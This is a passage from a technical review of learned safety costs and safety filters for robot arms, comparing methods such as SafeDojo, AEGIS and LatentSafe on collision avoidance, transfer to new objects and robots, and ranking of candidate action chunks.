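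WMPO is the closest match to *SafeDojo*, since it also trains one policy per task inside a world model. *SafeDojo* scored 8.4 points higher than WMPO on safe success on Level I and 3.5 points higher on Level II. This suggests that the learned cost helps, but less with new layouts. However, the two methods differ in other ways, and WoVR, which has no safety cost, avoided collisions on Level II slightly more often than *SafeDojo* did.

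*SafeDojo* leads SafeVLA on Level I because it finishes more tasks. About 83% of each method's successful runs were free of collisions on Level I, and 87 to 88% were on Level II.

AEGIS avoided the most collisions on both levels, and its lead over *SafeDojo* grew from 9 points to 15. The growing lead makes sense because AEGIS locates the obstacle at the start of every run, and its barrier formula works the same way wherever the obstacle stands. But an arm can avoid collisions without finishing its task, as happened in 58% of Level II runs with AEGIS and 24% with *SafeDojo*.

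A written barrier doesn't always lower task success. English and colleagues report that AEGIS raised it from 51% to 68% with π0.5. In *SafeDojo*'s own runs, shown in the table, AEGIS cut it from 52% to 32% with a variant of OpenVLA. The difference could come from the policy or from how the filter was set up. An engineer could also run a barrier filter on top of a policy trained with a learned cost, but *SafeDojo* doesn't test that combination.

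### From simulated collisions to a real arm

*SafeDojo* also compared the methods on real Franka arms, with five tasks and ten trials per method on each task. Four tasks used one arm and the fifth used two. In every task, a box stood in the arm's path.

| Method | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 40% | 36% |
| WMPO | 52% | 18% |
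| WoVR | 66% | 22% |
| *SafeDojo* | 76% | 70% |

WMPO and WoVR both learned to do the tasks fairly well but touched the box in about two thirds of their successful runs. *SafeDojo* touched it in only 3 of 38. All the collisions in *SafeDojo*'s training data were simulated, so this is good evidence that what its policy learned about contact carries over to real objects.

The real-robot test is weaker evidence about new layouts, because *SafeDojo* adapted to the robot with 50 collision-free demonstrations of each task. The results for single tasks are also very uncertain. For example, *SafeDojo* moved a bowl to a plate safely in nine of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 56% to nearly 100%. The totals are more reliable. *SafeDojo* had 35 safe successes in 50 trials and SafeVLA had 18, a gap too large to explain by chance in the trials. But each total reflects the particular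 policies that the team trained, and another training run could give different totals.

### New objects and new hazards

A new object can look different, behave differently, or both. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with the open bag of sweets. They trained LatentSafe on 1,300 runs with a red Skittles bag: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag cleanly, and 150 in which it spilled the sweets.

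With the familiar bag, a policy that tended to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one sweet.

For the new objects, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. It prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and feel like paper. With one of them, the filter started to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it.

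The two parts of the world model may explain why it handles new colours better than new materials. The encoder is a large network trained beforehand on many images, so it can recognise a purple bag as a bag. The part that predicts motion learned only from the red bag and has no information about how a stiffer bag tips. A few replays can't confirm this explanation, but they do show that success with new colours is little evidence of success with new materials.

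A hazard can also be new because somebody changes the rules. A region of the table may be free one day and off limits the next. Agrawal and colleagues let the user specify the hazard with a picture, for example one showing objects in the forbidden region. Their filter computes a margin from the current latent $z$ and the latent of that picture, $z_c$:

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\text{sim}\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big).$$

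The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. $P$ is a small network that keeps the features relevant to the hazard, such as the positions of objects. A state counts as a failure when its margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$. During training, the program picks random images from the world model's data and treats each one as the hazard, so the filter learns to avoid whatever the image shows.

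The simulated car test used 50 different pictures. The filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. (The paper lists these as false positives, but its figures are consistent only if "safe" is the positive class.) Without the network $P$, 48% of unsafe states were classified as safe, so the world model's own latents evidently don't capture the kind of similarity needed for a safety rule.

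One experiment, on a real arm sweeping objects across a table, compared the adjustable filter with three fixed ones, each trained for a different region. All three fixed filters scored a hazard between two of those regions as safe, while the adjustable filter detected it. But the method handles only pictures like those in the world model's training data. They can show new combinations of familiar things, but not a spill if the training data contained none. The method also needs many labels to train $P$.

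### New robots

A cost transfers most easily to a new robot if it depends only on things both robots share. Anwar and colleagues showed this in 2021 with constraints inferred from expert behaviour. Their expert was a simulated ant robot that never went more than 3 units left of its starting point. They used the inferred constraint to train two other robots: the same ant with two legs disabled, and a point robot rewarded for moving in a circle of radius 10. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden area, so the reward and the constraint conflicted.

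Both robots performed as well as an expert that knew the true constraint. The robots also avoided all violations with constraints learned by two comparison methods, but those constraints were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraint.

This is a favourable case for transfer, because the hazard is a straight line on the floor. Most of the ant's 113 state readings describe its own body and have no equivalent for the point agent, so Anwar and colleagues had to train a separate version of the constraint that used only the ant's two position coordinates. They could choose those inputs because they knew what the hazard depended on, which nobody would know for a hazard that is hard to describe.

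*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to environments where the same action can have different outcomes. Its cost is a weighted sum of features. Training raises the weight of a feature that appears more often in the policy's runs than in the expert's. A small network can learn the features, so an engineer doesn't have to list them. But if the features describe the first robot's joints, the cost still can't be applied to a robot without those joints.

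In a harder test, described earlier, Chirra and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a cost learned from a simpler robot. The four-legged robot was about as safe as when trained with the true cost, but it earned 17 to 26% less reward.

### New tasks and the problem with critics

Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) training a safety critic on one task and using it to rule out risky actions while the agent learns the next. The agent would then make most of its mistakes on the first task, perhaps in a simulator, and start the second already able to predict which actions to avoid.

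A critic is harder to transfer than an immediate cost because its prediction depends on the policy that acts next. If the old policy always steered well around the carton, the critic will still assign low risk to a position from which the new policy drives straight into the carton.

Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem when they built a critic of this kind to compare with LatentSafe. They trained it on a policy optimized only to keep the predicted risk low, so that the critic could supervise any other policy. Both filters used the same world model and failure labels. The task was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, in 50 arrangements.

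| Filter | Safe success | Red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Critic, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Critic, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the critic's threshold prevented three more falls but left 70% of the runs unfinished. Moving this critic to a new task would probably require tuning the threshold again, which means more accidents. Nakamura and colleagues describe LatentSafe as less sensitive to the threshold, but they report only one threshold for it. LatentSafe's improvement over no filter is also uncertain, since chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The critic ran in the scene it was trained for, so the test covers a new policy but not a new task.

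### Staying close to the data, or flagging what is unfamiliar

One way to handle novelty is to avoid using the network on unfamiliar states. LatentSafe starts every imagined run from a real recorded image and stops after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data. Gorbov and colleagues have a second policy set goals only about ten steps ahead, where the cost model is accurate, and report that their world model diverges over longer horizons. These limits help during training, but a deployed robot may still encounter unfamiliar states, such as a bag stiffer than those in its training data.

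Another response is to measure the size of the errors and widen the margin to match. Agrawal and colleagues set their threshold $\delta$ with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. They collect $N$ pairs of images that people would regard as showing the same hazard, compute the margin for each pair, and sort the results from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value at position $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. With 99 pairs and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 90th value. A new pair then has at least a 90% chance of falling on the correct side of the threshold.

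That guarantee holds only if the new pair comes from the same source as the 99, so it doesn't apply in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also covers only the margin for the current state. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the value function, which accounts for future states, and assume that the extra error is small.

Uncertainty-aware filters address unfamiliar inputs directly. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy introduced one in 2025, in *Uncertainty-Aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. The filter treats the world model's own uncertainty as a sign of danger. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and compare their predictions, which tend to agree on familiar inputs and spread apart on unfamiliar ones. In simplified form, the margin becomes

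$$\ell'(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \epsilon - u(z)\},$$

where $u$ is the disagreement and $\epsilon$ is the most that the engineer will accept. Suppose the ordinary margin is +0.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the copies disagree by 0.05, the new margin is +0.15 and the state still counts as safe. If they disagree by 0.5, it is −0.3 and the state counts as a failure, even though no copy predicts an accident. A value function computed from this margin steers the robot away before it reaches the unfamiliar state. Agrawal and colleagues cite the work by Seo and colleagues as an example of a filter that keeps a robot from toppling complex structures.

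This approach replaces some misses with false alarms. The car that had never turned right would still avoid right turns, even safe ones. The approach also depends on the encoder, whose latents are the copies' input. If the encoder gives a stiff bag almost the same latent as a soft one, the copies may agree on a wrong prediction.

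## Telling safe from unsafe action chunks at the same state

Suppose a gripper is 2 cm from a milk carton and the robot policy proposes 16 action chunks. To pick a safe one, a filter needs a prediction of which chunks will miss the carton. A predictor can detect that the gripper is in a dangerous position without being able to distinguish safe chunks from unsafe ones, and pooled AUROC does little to show whether it can distinguish them.

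### Two states and 32 chunks

Suppose there are two states with 16 action chunks each. At state A, the gripper is next to the carton, and 12 of the chunks would hit it. At state B, the gripper is far away, and only 1 chunk would hit it. If a predictor outputs the fraction of chunks at the state that would hit the carton, regardless of the chunk it is scoring, every chunk at A scores 0.75 and every chunk at B scores about 0.06.

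The 13 unsafe and 19 safe chunks make 247 pairs, and a tie counts as half a win:

| Unsafe chunk from | Safe chunk from | Pairs | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 180 | 180 |
| A | A | 48 | 24 |
| B | B | 15 | 7.5 |
| B | A | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 247 | 211.5 |

The predictor gives all the chunks at a given state the same score, so its AUROC within each state is 0.5, even though its pooled AUROC is 211.5/247, or 0.856. A filter using this predictor could only pick among those chunks at random, and at state A the arm would hit the carton three times out of four.

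Conversely, a predictor might score every unsafe chunk above every safe one at the same state, but mistakenly score all of B's chunks above all of A's. Picking the lowest-scoring chunk would be safe at both states, yet the pooled AUROC would be only 0.27.

In this example, 63 of the 247 pairs come from a single state. In a test with hundreds of states, such pairs usually make up less than 1% of the total, so the pooled figure depends almost entirely on comparisons between different states.

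### A filter that uses the simulator itself

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured both abilities entirely in simulation. The study first uses the simulator itself as a world model that makes no errors. Vision-language-action policies choose their actions partly at random, so running one 16 times gives 16 different chunks. Each chunk has ten actions and lasts half a second. The robot executes the first five actions and then runs the policy again.

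At each of these decisions, Bolla's filter does the following:

1. It saves the simulator's state, runs the policy's first chunk, and restores the state. If the chunk breaks no safety rule, the robot executes it.
2. Otherwise, the filter simulates the other 15 chunks and picks the one with the fewest violations.
3. If all 16 chunks break a rule, the filter also tries two fallback motions. One lifts the gripper about 2 cm, and the other also moves it about 1.2 cm away from the nearest object that isn't part of the task. The robot executes a fallback if it causes fewer violations.

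A chunk breaks a rule if it moves an unrelated object more than 5 mm, causes a contact force above 200 newtons, makes the arm hit itself, or tilts a carried object too far.

Bolla tested the filter with three policies on several sets of simulated tasks. The filter raised the share of runs without a violation in all eight combinations of policy and task set, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, the share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Task success fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. The filter overrode the policy in only 4.9% of decisions.

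The filter is too slow for a real robot. When the first chunk was unsafe, the simulations took 5 to 8 seconds on Bolla's hardware, while the five actions the robot executes last a quarter of a second. The filter is meant to show how much safer a robot could be by choosing its action chunks well.

### Six critics and a distance rule

Bolla then trained six safety critics to predict whether a chunk would break a rule. To get the labels, Bolla ran all 16 chunks in the simulator at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics took the chunk as input, along with exact object positions, the policy's internal features or camera images. The sixth received only the state.

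On new layouts, the five critics whose input included the action chunk had pooled AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864. The critic given only the state also reached 0.864, so adding the chunk didn't improve the best score. For chunks at the same state, the five critics had AUROCs of 0.551 to 0.560, close to chance.

Lack of relevant training data could explain this. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, or 3.6%, had both safe and unsafe chunks. In the rest, all 16 chunks had the same label, so a critic could fit those labels just by recognising the state. But Bolla found only weak support for this explanation. Ranking improved slightly when the critics trained on all the mixed decisions instead of a quarter of them, but the rate of safe choices did not change detectably. Giving the mixed decisions more weight didn't help, and neither did training on them alone or using a loss designed for ranking.

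The best critic still did better than random choice. At 104 test decisions where the policy's first chunk was unsafe but a safe one was available, it picked a safe chunk 56% of the time (95% interval: 47% to 64%), compared with 39% for random choice. The exact simulator always finds a safe chunk at such decisions, so the critic closed a little over a quarter of the gap between random choice and the simulator.

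Models that predict the outcome of a chunk did no better at ranking. A network that predicted object positions had a within-state AUROC of 0.571. Bolla also tested Cosmos Policy, which generates images of the outcome along with the actions. Its median error in predicting where disturbed objects would end up was 6.5 mm, while assuming that nothing moved gave an error of 5.8 mm.

A hand-written rule that preferred chunks with more distance between the gripper and unrelated objects also ranked chunks no better than the critics did. One likely reason is that this distance ignores tilting and contact by whatever the gripper is carrying. Bolla didn't use the rule to control the robot, so the result doesn't contradict the success of barrier filters such as AEGIS. Those filters can also correct an action, so they don't depend on the policy proposing a safe one.

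### What a few millimetres of error do

Bolla's lookahead filter applies written safety rules to exact positions, but a real robot has only estimates. To measure the effect of errors, Bolla added a new random error at every decision to the position the filter received for each object the robot wasn't touching. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks, and 34% on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 figure is less certain because its interval overlaps with the exact filter's.

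The position errors made the filter much worse at choosing a safe action chunk, but affected its detection of unsafe ones much less. In saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still recognised an unsafe first chunk with an AUROC of 0.95. But it picked a safe alternative only 61% of the time, down from 100%, where random choice would succeed 28% of the time. Presumably, the positions were accurate enough to show that the gripper was heading for an object, but not to show which of several similar paths would avoid it.

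Some of the lost safety gain came from how Bolla wrote the displacement rule, which counts an object as disturbed once it is 5 mm from its starting position. At the largest error tested, an untouched object has about an 18% chance at each decision of appearing to have already moved that far. The filter then can't register a new violation. When Bolla removed this problem by shifting the starting position by the same amount as the object, the loss fell from 70% to 39% on LIBERO-Spatial and from 34% to 21% on LIBERO-10.

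The median error also doesn't reflect rare large errors. Bolla trained a network to read positions from camera images. The network's median error for unrelated objects was 0.56 mm, but one estimate in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm. Random shifts with a similar median exceed 1 mm less than 10% of the time. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 points smaller with the camera-based positions than with those random shifts. Widening a safety margin to match a tracker's typical error would therefore leave the most harmful errors uncovered.

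No real robot could match the exact simulator, however good its cameras. On LIBERO-Spatial, with all the safety rules in force, a median error of 0.01 mm cut the rate of safe choices from 100% to 82%. On LIBERO-10, changing the friction by 10% did more harm than a position error of 9.4 mm.

### Lifting the arm instead of choosing

Choosing among the policy's chunks turned out to matter less than the two fallback motions. Bolla tested each part of the filter alone with π0.5, which gives these gains in the share of safe runs:

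| Version of the filter | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Chooses among chunks, no fallbacks | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |
| Uses fallbacks, no choice among chunks | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |

The differences between the full filter and the fallback-only version could be due to chance. On LIBERO-10, task success fell by 7 points with fallbacks alone and by 5 with the full filter.

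Fallbacks are important because the policy often proposes no safe chunk. At 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 chunks was safe. Bolla examined 106 decisions where all 16 chunks failed. Drawing new random chunks provided a safe option at 6% of them, holding the arm still at 66%, and moving the arm first at 76%.

A lift differs much more from the policy's first chunk than the 16 chunks differ from one another, so a learned cost critic might compare the lift with the first chunk more reliably than it compares the 16 chunks. This is a guess, because Bolla tested the fallbacks only with the exact simulator.

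### Learned scores that did improve the choice

Zhong and colleagues, whose system predicts the latents each candidate chunk would lead to, had better results with learned ranking. They planned to test offline whether the top-ranked chunk had a better outcome than the policy's first proposal, but never ran that test. When they used the ranking to control a simulated robot, with 600 runs per setting, it cut the share of runs with a collision from 18% to 9% and raised task success from 54% to 59%. With their hand-written safety shield also in place, ranking reduced collisions only from 4% to 3%, but raised task success from 55% to 62%.

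The drop from 18% to 9% is too large to be chance. Ranking may have worked better here because the candidates probably differ more than 16 samples from one policy. Zhong and colleagues describe a set that combines chunks from the robot policy, a motion planner and a library of fixed skills. Their score also includes a hand-written penalty for jerky movements and for straying from the normal path, which may have helped. They didn't test random choice without the shield, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the learned collision predictor.

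A critic can also be useful even if it ranks most pairs poorly. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested this for task success instead of safety. At each step, the agent tried four candidate actions in a copy of the environment, and a critic scored the resulting states. The critic ordered only 57% of pairs correctly, but choosing by its scores raised success to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the candidates. Most of its errors were on pairs it scored similarly. It correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other failed in all three.

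*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from choosing candidates by a learned score. The study tested Cosmos Policy on simulated kitchen tasks, again measuring task success. It ran 16 candidates from each of 48 states, and only six states had both successes and failures. Always choosing the best candidate would have raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%. In a separate test on more tasks, choosing among four candidates by the model's own value estimate gave 66.8% success, compared with 65.9% without selection, a difference well within the uncertainty.

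If decisions that matter are this rare, training could concentrate on them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiVeR*, do this by measuring how much the policy's candidates differ at each state. They give the state a training weight of

$$w_t = e^{\beta \tilde u_t},$$

where $\tilde u_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the candidates' disagreement is above or below the run's average, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect. With $\beta=1$, a state one standard deviation above average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one. The method raised task success by up to 13.6 points over taking the policy's first sample and by up to 3.4 points over the best competing method. Nobody has tested it on safety violations, and Bolla's own attempts at reweighting didn't help.

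Some training methods may make a critic worse at ranking candidate actions. Conservative Q-learning lowers the critic's values for actions that are rare in the data, to avoid overestimating them. *VGAS* (2026) reports that this tends to shrink the differences between the values of similar candidates. The candidates were judged by their closeness to an expert's action, so the result is only indirectly relevant to safety.

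### Safe for now, with no way to finish

Even a filter that ranks immediate danger perfectly can choose badly. The arm might steer into a narrow gap behind the carton without touching anything, then find no safe way to reach the plate. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call this a safe dead end. In the simplest form of their ideal rule, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

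$$q(a) \propto \pi(a)\,P(\text{safe completion}\mid a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy would choose $a$, and the other factor is the chance that the policy would then finish the task within the safety limit. Suppose the policy chooses the gap with probability 0.6 and a detour with probability 0.3, but would finish safely 10% of the time from the gap and 50% from the detour. The products are 0.06 and 0.15, so the detour is the better choice.

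Calculating the chance of safe completion for every action would take too long, so Nguyen and colleagues use a hand-written score based on the robot's recent history. Their method, VICS-G, intervenes mainly when the policy is about to repeat a move that failed or was linked to a collision. It then ranks the most likely actions by the policy's preference, short-term risk and prospects for continuing. VICS-G takes safety costs directly from the simulator, so its results show what reranking can achieve with those costs, but not how well it would work with learned ones.

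They tested it on Safety-CHORES, a benchmark in which simulated robots find, pick up and fetch objects indoors. They compared it with RCD, which combines the policy's preference with immediate risk only. For each task, they used one policy trained for task success and another trained for safety as well.

| Task and policy | Success: policy alone | Success: RCD | Success: VICS-G | Cost: policy alone | Cost: RCD | Cost: VICS-G |
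|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 89.4% | 77.5% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find, standard | 78.0% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Fetch, standard | 48.8% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

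RCD had the lowest cost in every row but completed fewer tasks. Its runs were also shorter, which lowers the total cost by leaving less time to cause harm. VICS-G kept the average run length within one step of the original and lowered the cost by 2% to 57%. These averages have no uncertainty ranges, and Nguyen and colleagues tuned the method on about a tenth of the episodes, so the smaller gains could be noise.

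Much of the reduction in cost probably comes from parts of the method other than looking ahead. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the look-ahead part of the score, which represents the prospects for continuing, the average cost rose in four of the six settings. In the standard "find" setting, removing it lowered the cost and raised success by 3 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried estimating the chance of safe completion directly. They simulated four continuations for each of up to three actions, at no more than one decision per run. On the safety-trained "fetch" task, the share of runs that finished without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more runs out of 172. This increase could easily be due to chance.

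### What group-relative training needs

*SafeDojo* uses its cost head to compare whole runs during training, where the difference between detecting danger and choosing safer actions may also matter. GRPO scores each of the 16 attempts at a scene against the group's average, so any part of the predicted cost that they all share cancels out. Every attempt starts from the same latent, so a head that had only learned to recognise dangerous scenes would predict the same cost for all 16 first chunks. The head's high pooled AUROC doesn't show that it can tell safer chunks from less safe ones at the same state.

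This concern is an inference from the training formula, and nobody has tested it. Full runs differ far more than single chunks do, because a 240-step run has 30 chunks and the 16 attempts are usually in different states after the first one. A head that only recognised dangerous states could still assign a higher cost to an attempt that ended up pressed against the carton, which may be enough to improve the policy. Bolla's within-state AUROC of about 0.55 for half-second chunks is therefore a poor guide to how well *SafeDojo*'s head ranks whole runs.

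The head may still rank chunks at the same state poorly, because it learns from recorded runs, which include the outcome of only one chunk per state. Bolla's critics ranked chunks poorly even though they were trained on the outcomes of all 16. Also, if all 16 attempts are about equally safe, dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify small errors in the head's scores until they affect training as much as real differences would.

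Researchers could answer the question with the simulator that supplied *SafeDojo*'s contact labels. They could run the policy 16 times from each starting scene, record which runs touched an obstacle, and calculate the AUROC of the head's run costs within each group of 16.

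## Hazards that a learned cost misses

A learned cost can miss a hazard for four reasons. The labels may not mark the event as harmful, the camera may not capture it, the encoder may discard it, or the predictor may score it wrongly even though its input contains enough information. In use, all four look the same, as a dangerous step with a low score. Each needs a different repair, so engineers need a test for each cause.

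| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The label leaves out the harm | A hard blow to the carton has the same label as a light touch | Check runs labelled safe against a separate record of harm, such as a force sensor or a person's review |
| The camera does not show the hazard | Wax overheats with little change in its appearance | Add a sensor that measures the hidden quantity, and see whether predictions improve |
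| The encoder discards the hazard | An obstacle is in the image but not in the latent | Build pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, and compare their latents |
| The predictor errs | The latents differ, but the dangerous one scores as safe | Train a second predictor on the same latents and labels, and see whether it catches the missed hazards |

More training data of the same kind helps mainly with the last cause.

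### Harms that the label leaves out

The contact labels in *SafeDojo* ignore force, so a hard blow can receive a lower cost than a light touch that lasts longer. Suppose one arm strikes the carton for a single step, hard enough to send it off the table, while another leans on it lightly for 16 steps. If the contact predictions are perfect, *SafeDojo*'s average over the 16 riskiest steps gives the blow a cost of 1/16, or about 0.06, and the leaning a cost of 1. A policy that struck the carton like this in every run would stay within the budget of 0.2.

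The labels also leave out near misses, such as a chunk that clears a glass by 1 mm. A slightly different grip would have caused contact, so recording near misses could reveal a dangerous pattern before the first collision.

Held-out accuracy can't reveal these gaps, because the held-out labels omit the same hazards. A head could reach an AUROC of 1 and still miss every spill. Finding the gaps requires a separate record of harm. For example, an engineer could apply Bolla's simulator rules to runs that the contact labels mark safe. The rule against moving unrelated objects would flag a run in which the bowl, rather than the arm, pushed the carton. For harms that nobody can write as a rule, people would have to watch a sample of the runs.

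### Hazards that the camera does not show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built two tasks for a real robot arm in which colour images lack information the safety filter needs. In the first, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax passes 72°C. Colour images show some melting but not whether the wax is too hot, a problem Kim and colleagues call an estimation gap. A filter trained on colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one trained on colour images alone lifted it in 3.

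The colour-only filter's world model missed about 18% of unsafe outcomes when predicting the results of recorded actions, no worse than the 20% missed by the model with infrared. But it raised false alarms on 17% of safe outcomes, compared with 0.4% for the infrared model. In one example, it predicted overheating while the arm was lifting the pan away from the heat. Such false alarms can cause accidents because the filter learns its escape manoeuvre from these predictions. If the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as staying put, training does not favour lifting.

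In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. A colour image shows a spill once it has happened but not whether the bottle is full, so the model has a prediction gap, meaning it can recognise a spill but not foresee it. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. A second model, which also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, did so for only one such chunk.

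The rice models looked almost identical in the offline test, each missing about 6% of unsafe outcomes. Many of the test clips probably showed rice that had already spilled, which either model can recognise. A test of how well models predict hazards should therefore count only hazards that have not yet begun.

To find estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label. Let $Y$ be the label and $X$ the observation. The normalised mutual information is at least

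$$1-\frac{H(P,Q)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label before anyone looks at the observation, and $H(P,Q)$ is the average cross-entropy loss of a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from the encoded observation. The result is 0 if the observation doesn't help and 1 if it settles the label.

Suppose 10% of frames are unsafe. A classifier that gives every frame a 10% chance of being unsafe is right 90% of the time if it calls them all safe, but its loss equals $H(Y)$, so its score on this measure is 0. A classifier that always gives the true label a probability of 0.9 has about a third of that loss and scores 0.68. The measure therefore separates useful from useless observations more sharply than accuracy does when hazards are uncommon:

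| Observation | Wax: information | Wax: accuracy | Rice: information | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.22 | 87% | 0.96 | 99% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.80 | 97% | 0.22 | 84% |
| Both | 0.85 | 98% | 0.97 | 99.5% |

The high score for colour images in the rice task shows that the measure can't detect a prediction gap. The wax scores also rest on little data, since the test set contained only four of the 40 recordings. Because the classifier works on the encoder's output, a low score could mean either that the image lacks the information or that the encoder lost it. Here it is fairly clear that the image lacks it, since colour images can't show temperature directly.

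The obvious repair is to give the robot the missing sensor, but Kim and colleagues tried a cheaper one that uses the infrared camera only during training. Their modified world model receives colour images and is trained to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The information score stayed low, at 0.15, because the extra training can't add temperature readings to a colour image, but the model got better at predicting that lifting the pan cools the wax.

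The new filter still timed its interventions poorly. On the infrared scale, where 0.75 counts as overheated, it stepped in at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with an infrared camera stepped in at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A cook could accept a robot that takes the pan off too early, but the method would be less useful where acting early is harmful.

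### Two states with one latent

A cost head on top of a world model computes its score from the latent $z$ and the action $u$. If the encoder maps two states to the same latent, the head must give them the same score for the same action. When that action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the head is wrong about one of them, and retraining the head can't fix this. The same applies to a safety critic, margin function or barrier function that takes the latent as input.

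An encoder can discard information about a hazard even when it does what it was trained to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For instance, when a robot arm is moving a bowl, a carton at the edge of the table may have no effect on how the bowl moves until the arm hits the carton.

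Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, estimate how much this costs a filter. Two recorded latents are almost never exactly equal, so they group similar latents and similar actions into cells. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe examples and $b_j$ hazards. The overlap is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard:

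$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose there are three cells, with 50 safe examples and no hazards in the first, 30 and 2 in the second, and 20 and 8 in the third. The overlap is 50/100, or 0.5. A filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole, and accepts no recorded hazard, has to refuse the second and third cells, which contain half of the safe examples. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is always the smallest share of safe examples that such a filter can refuse.

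A trained head can distinguish examples within a cell, so it can raise fewer false alarms than the overlap suggests. The overlap also depends on cell size and is almost bound to be high when cells are large. Mootz and colleagues sorted 96,000 examples into 900 cells, about 107 per cell, and about 17% of their data were hazards. Even a random grouping would put a hazard in nearly every cell. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders but means little as an absolute figure.

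### Three places to use the safety labels

The comparison by Mootz and colleagues uses a simulated ball that must roll through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random part of it. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. A world model plans the route, and a filter checks five pushes at a time. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball touch a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards.

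They built the filter in three ways:

- A classifier uses the latents of a frozen world model that never received safety labels.
- The world model learns to predict the safety labels along with everything else, and the classifier uses its latents.
- A separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the world model stays as it was.

Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it accepted 2% of hazards. To test whether the encoder had kept information about the block, they also made 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and the same action, but the block was in different places, so the action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the dangerous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

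| Measure | Frozen world model | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters met their target miss rate of about 2% on average, but the filter on the frozen world model missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards involve walls, and the ball's position and speed are enough to predict many of those. A filter can therefore have a low overall miss rate and still miss many hazards of one kind.

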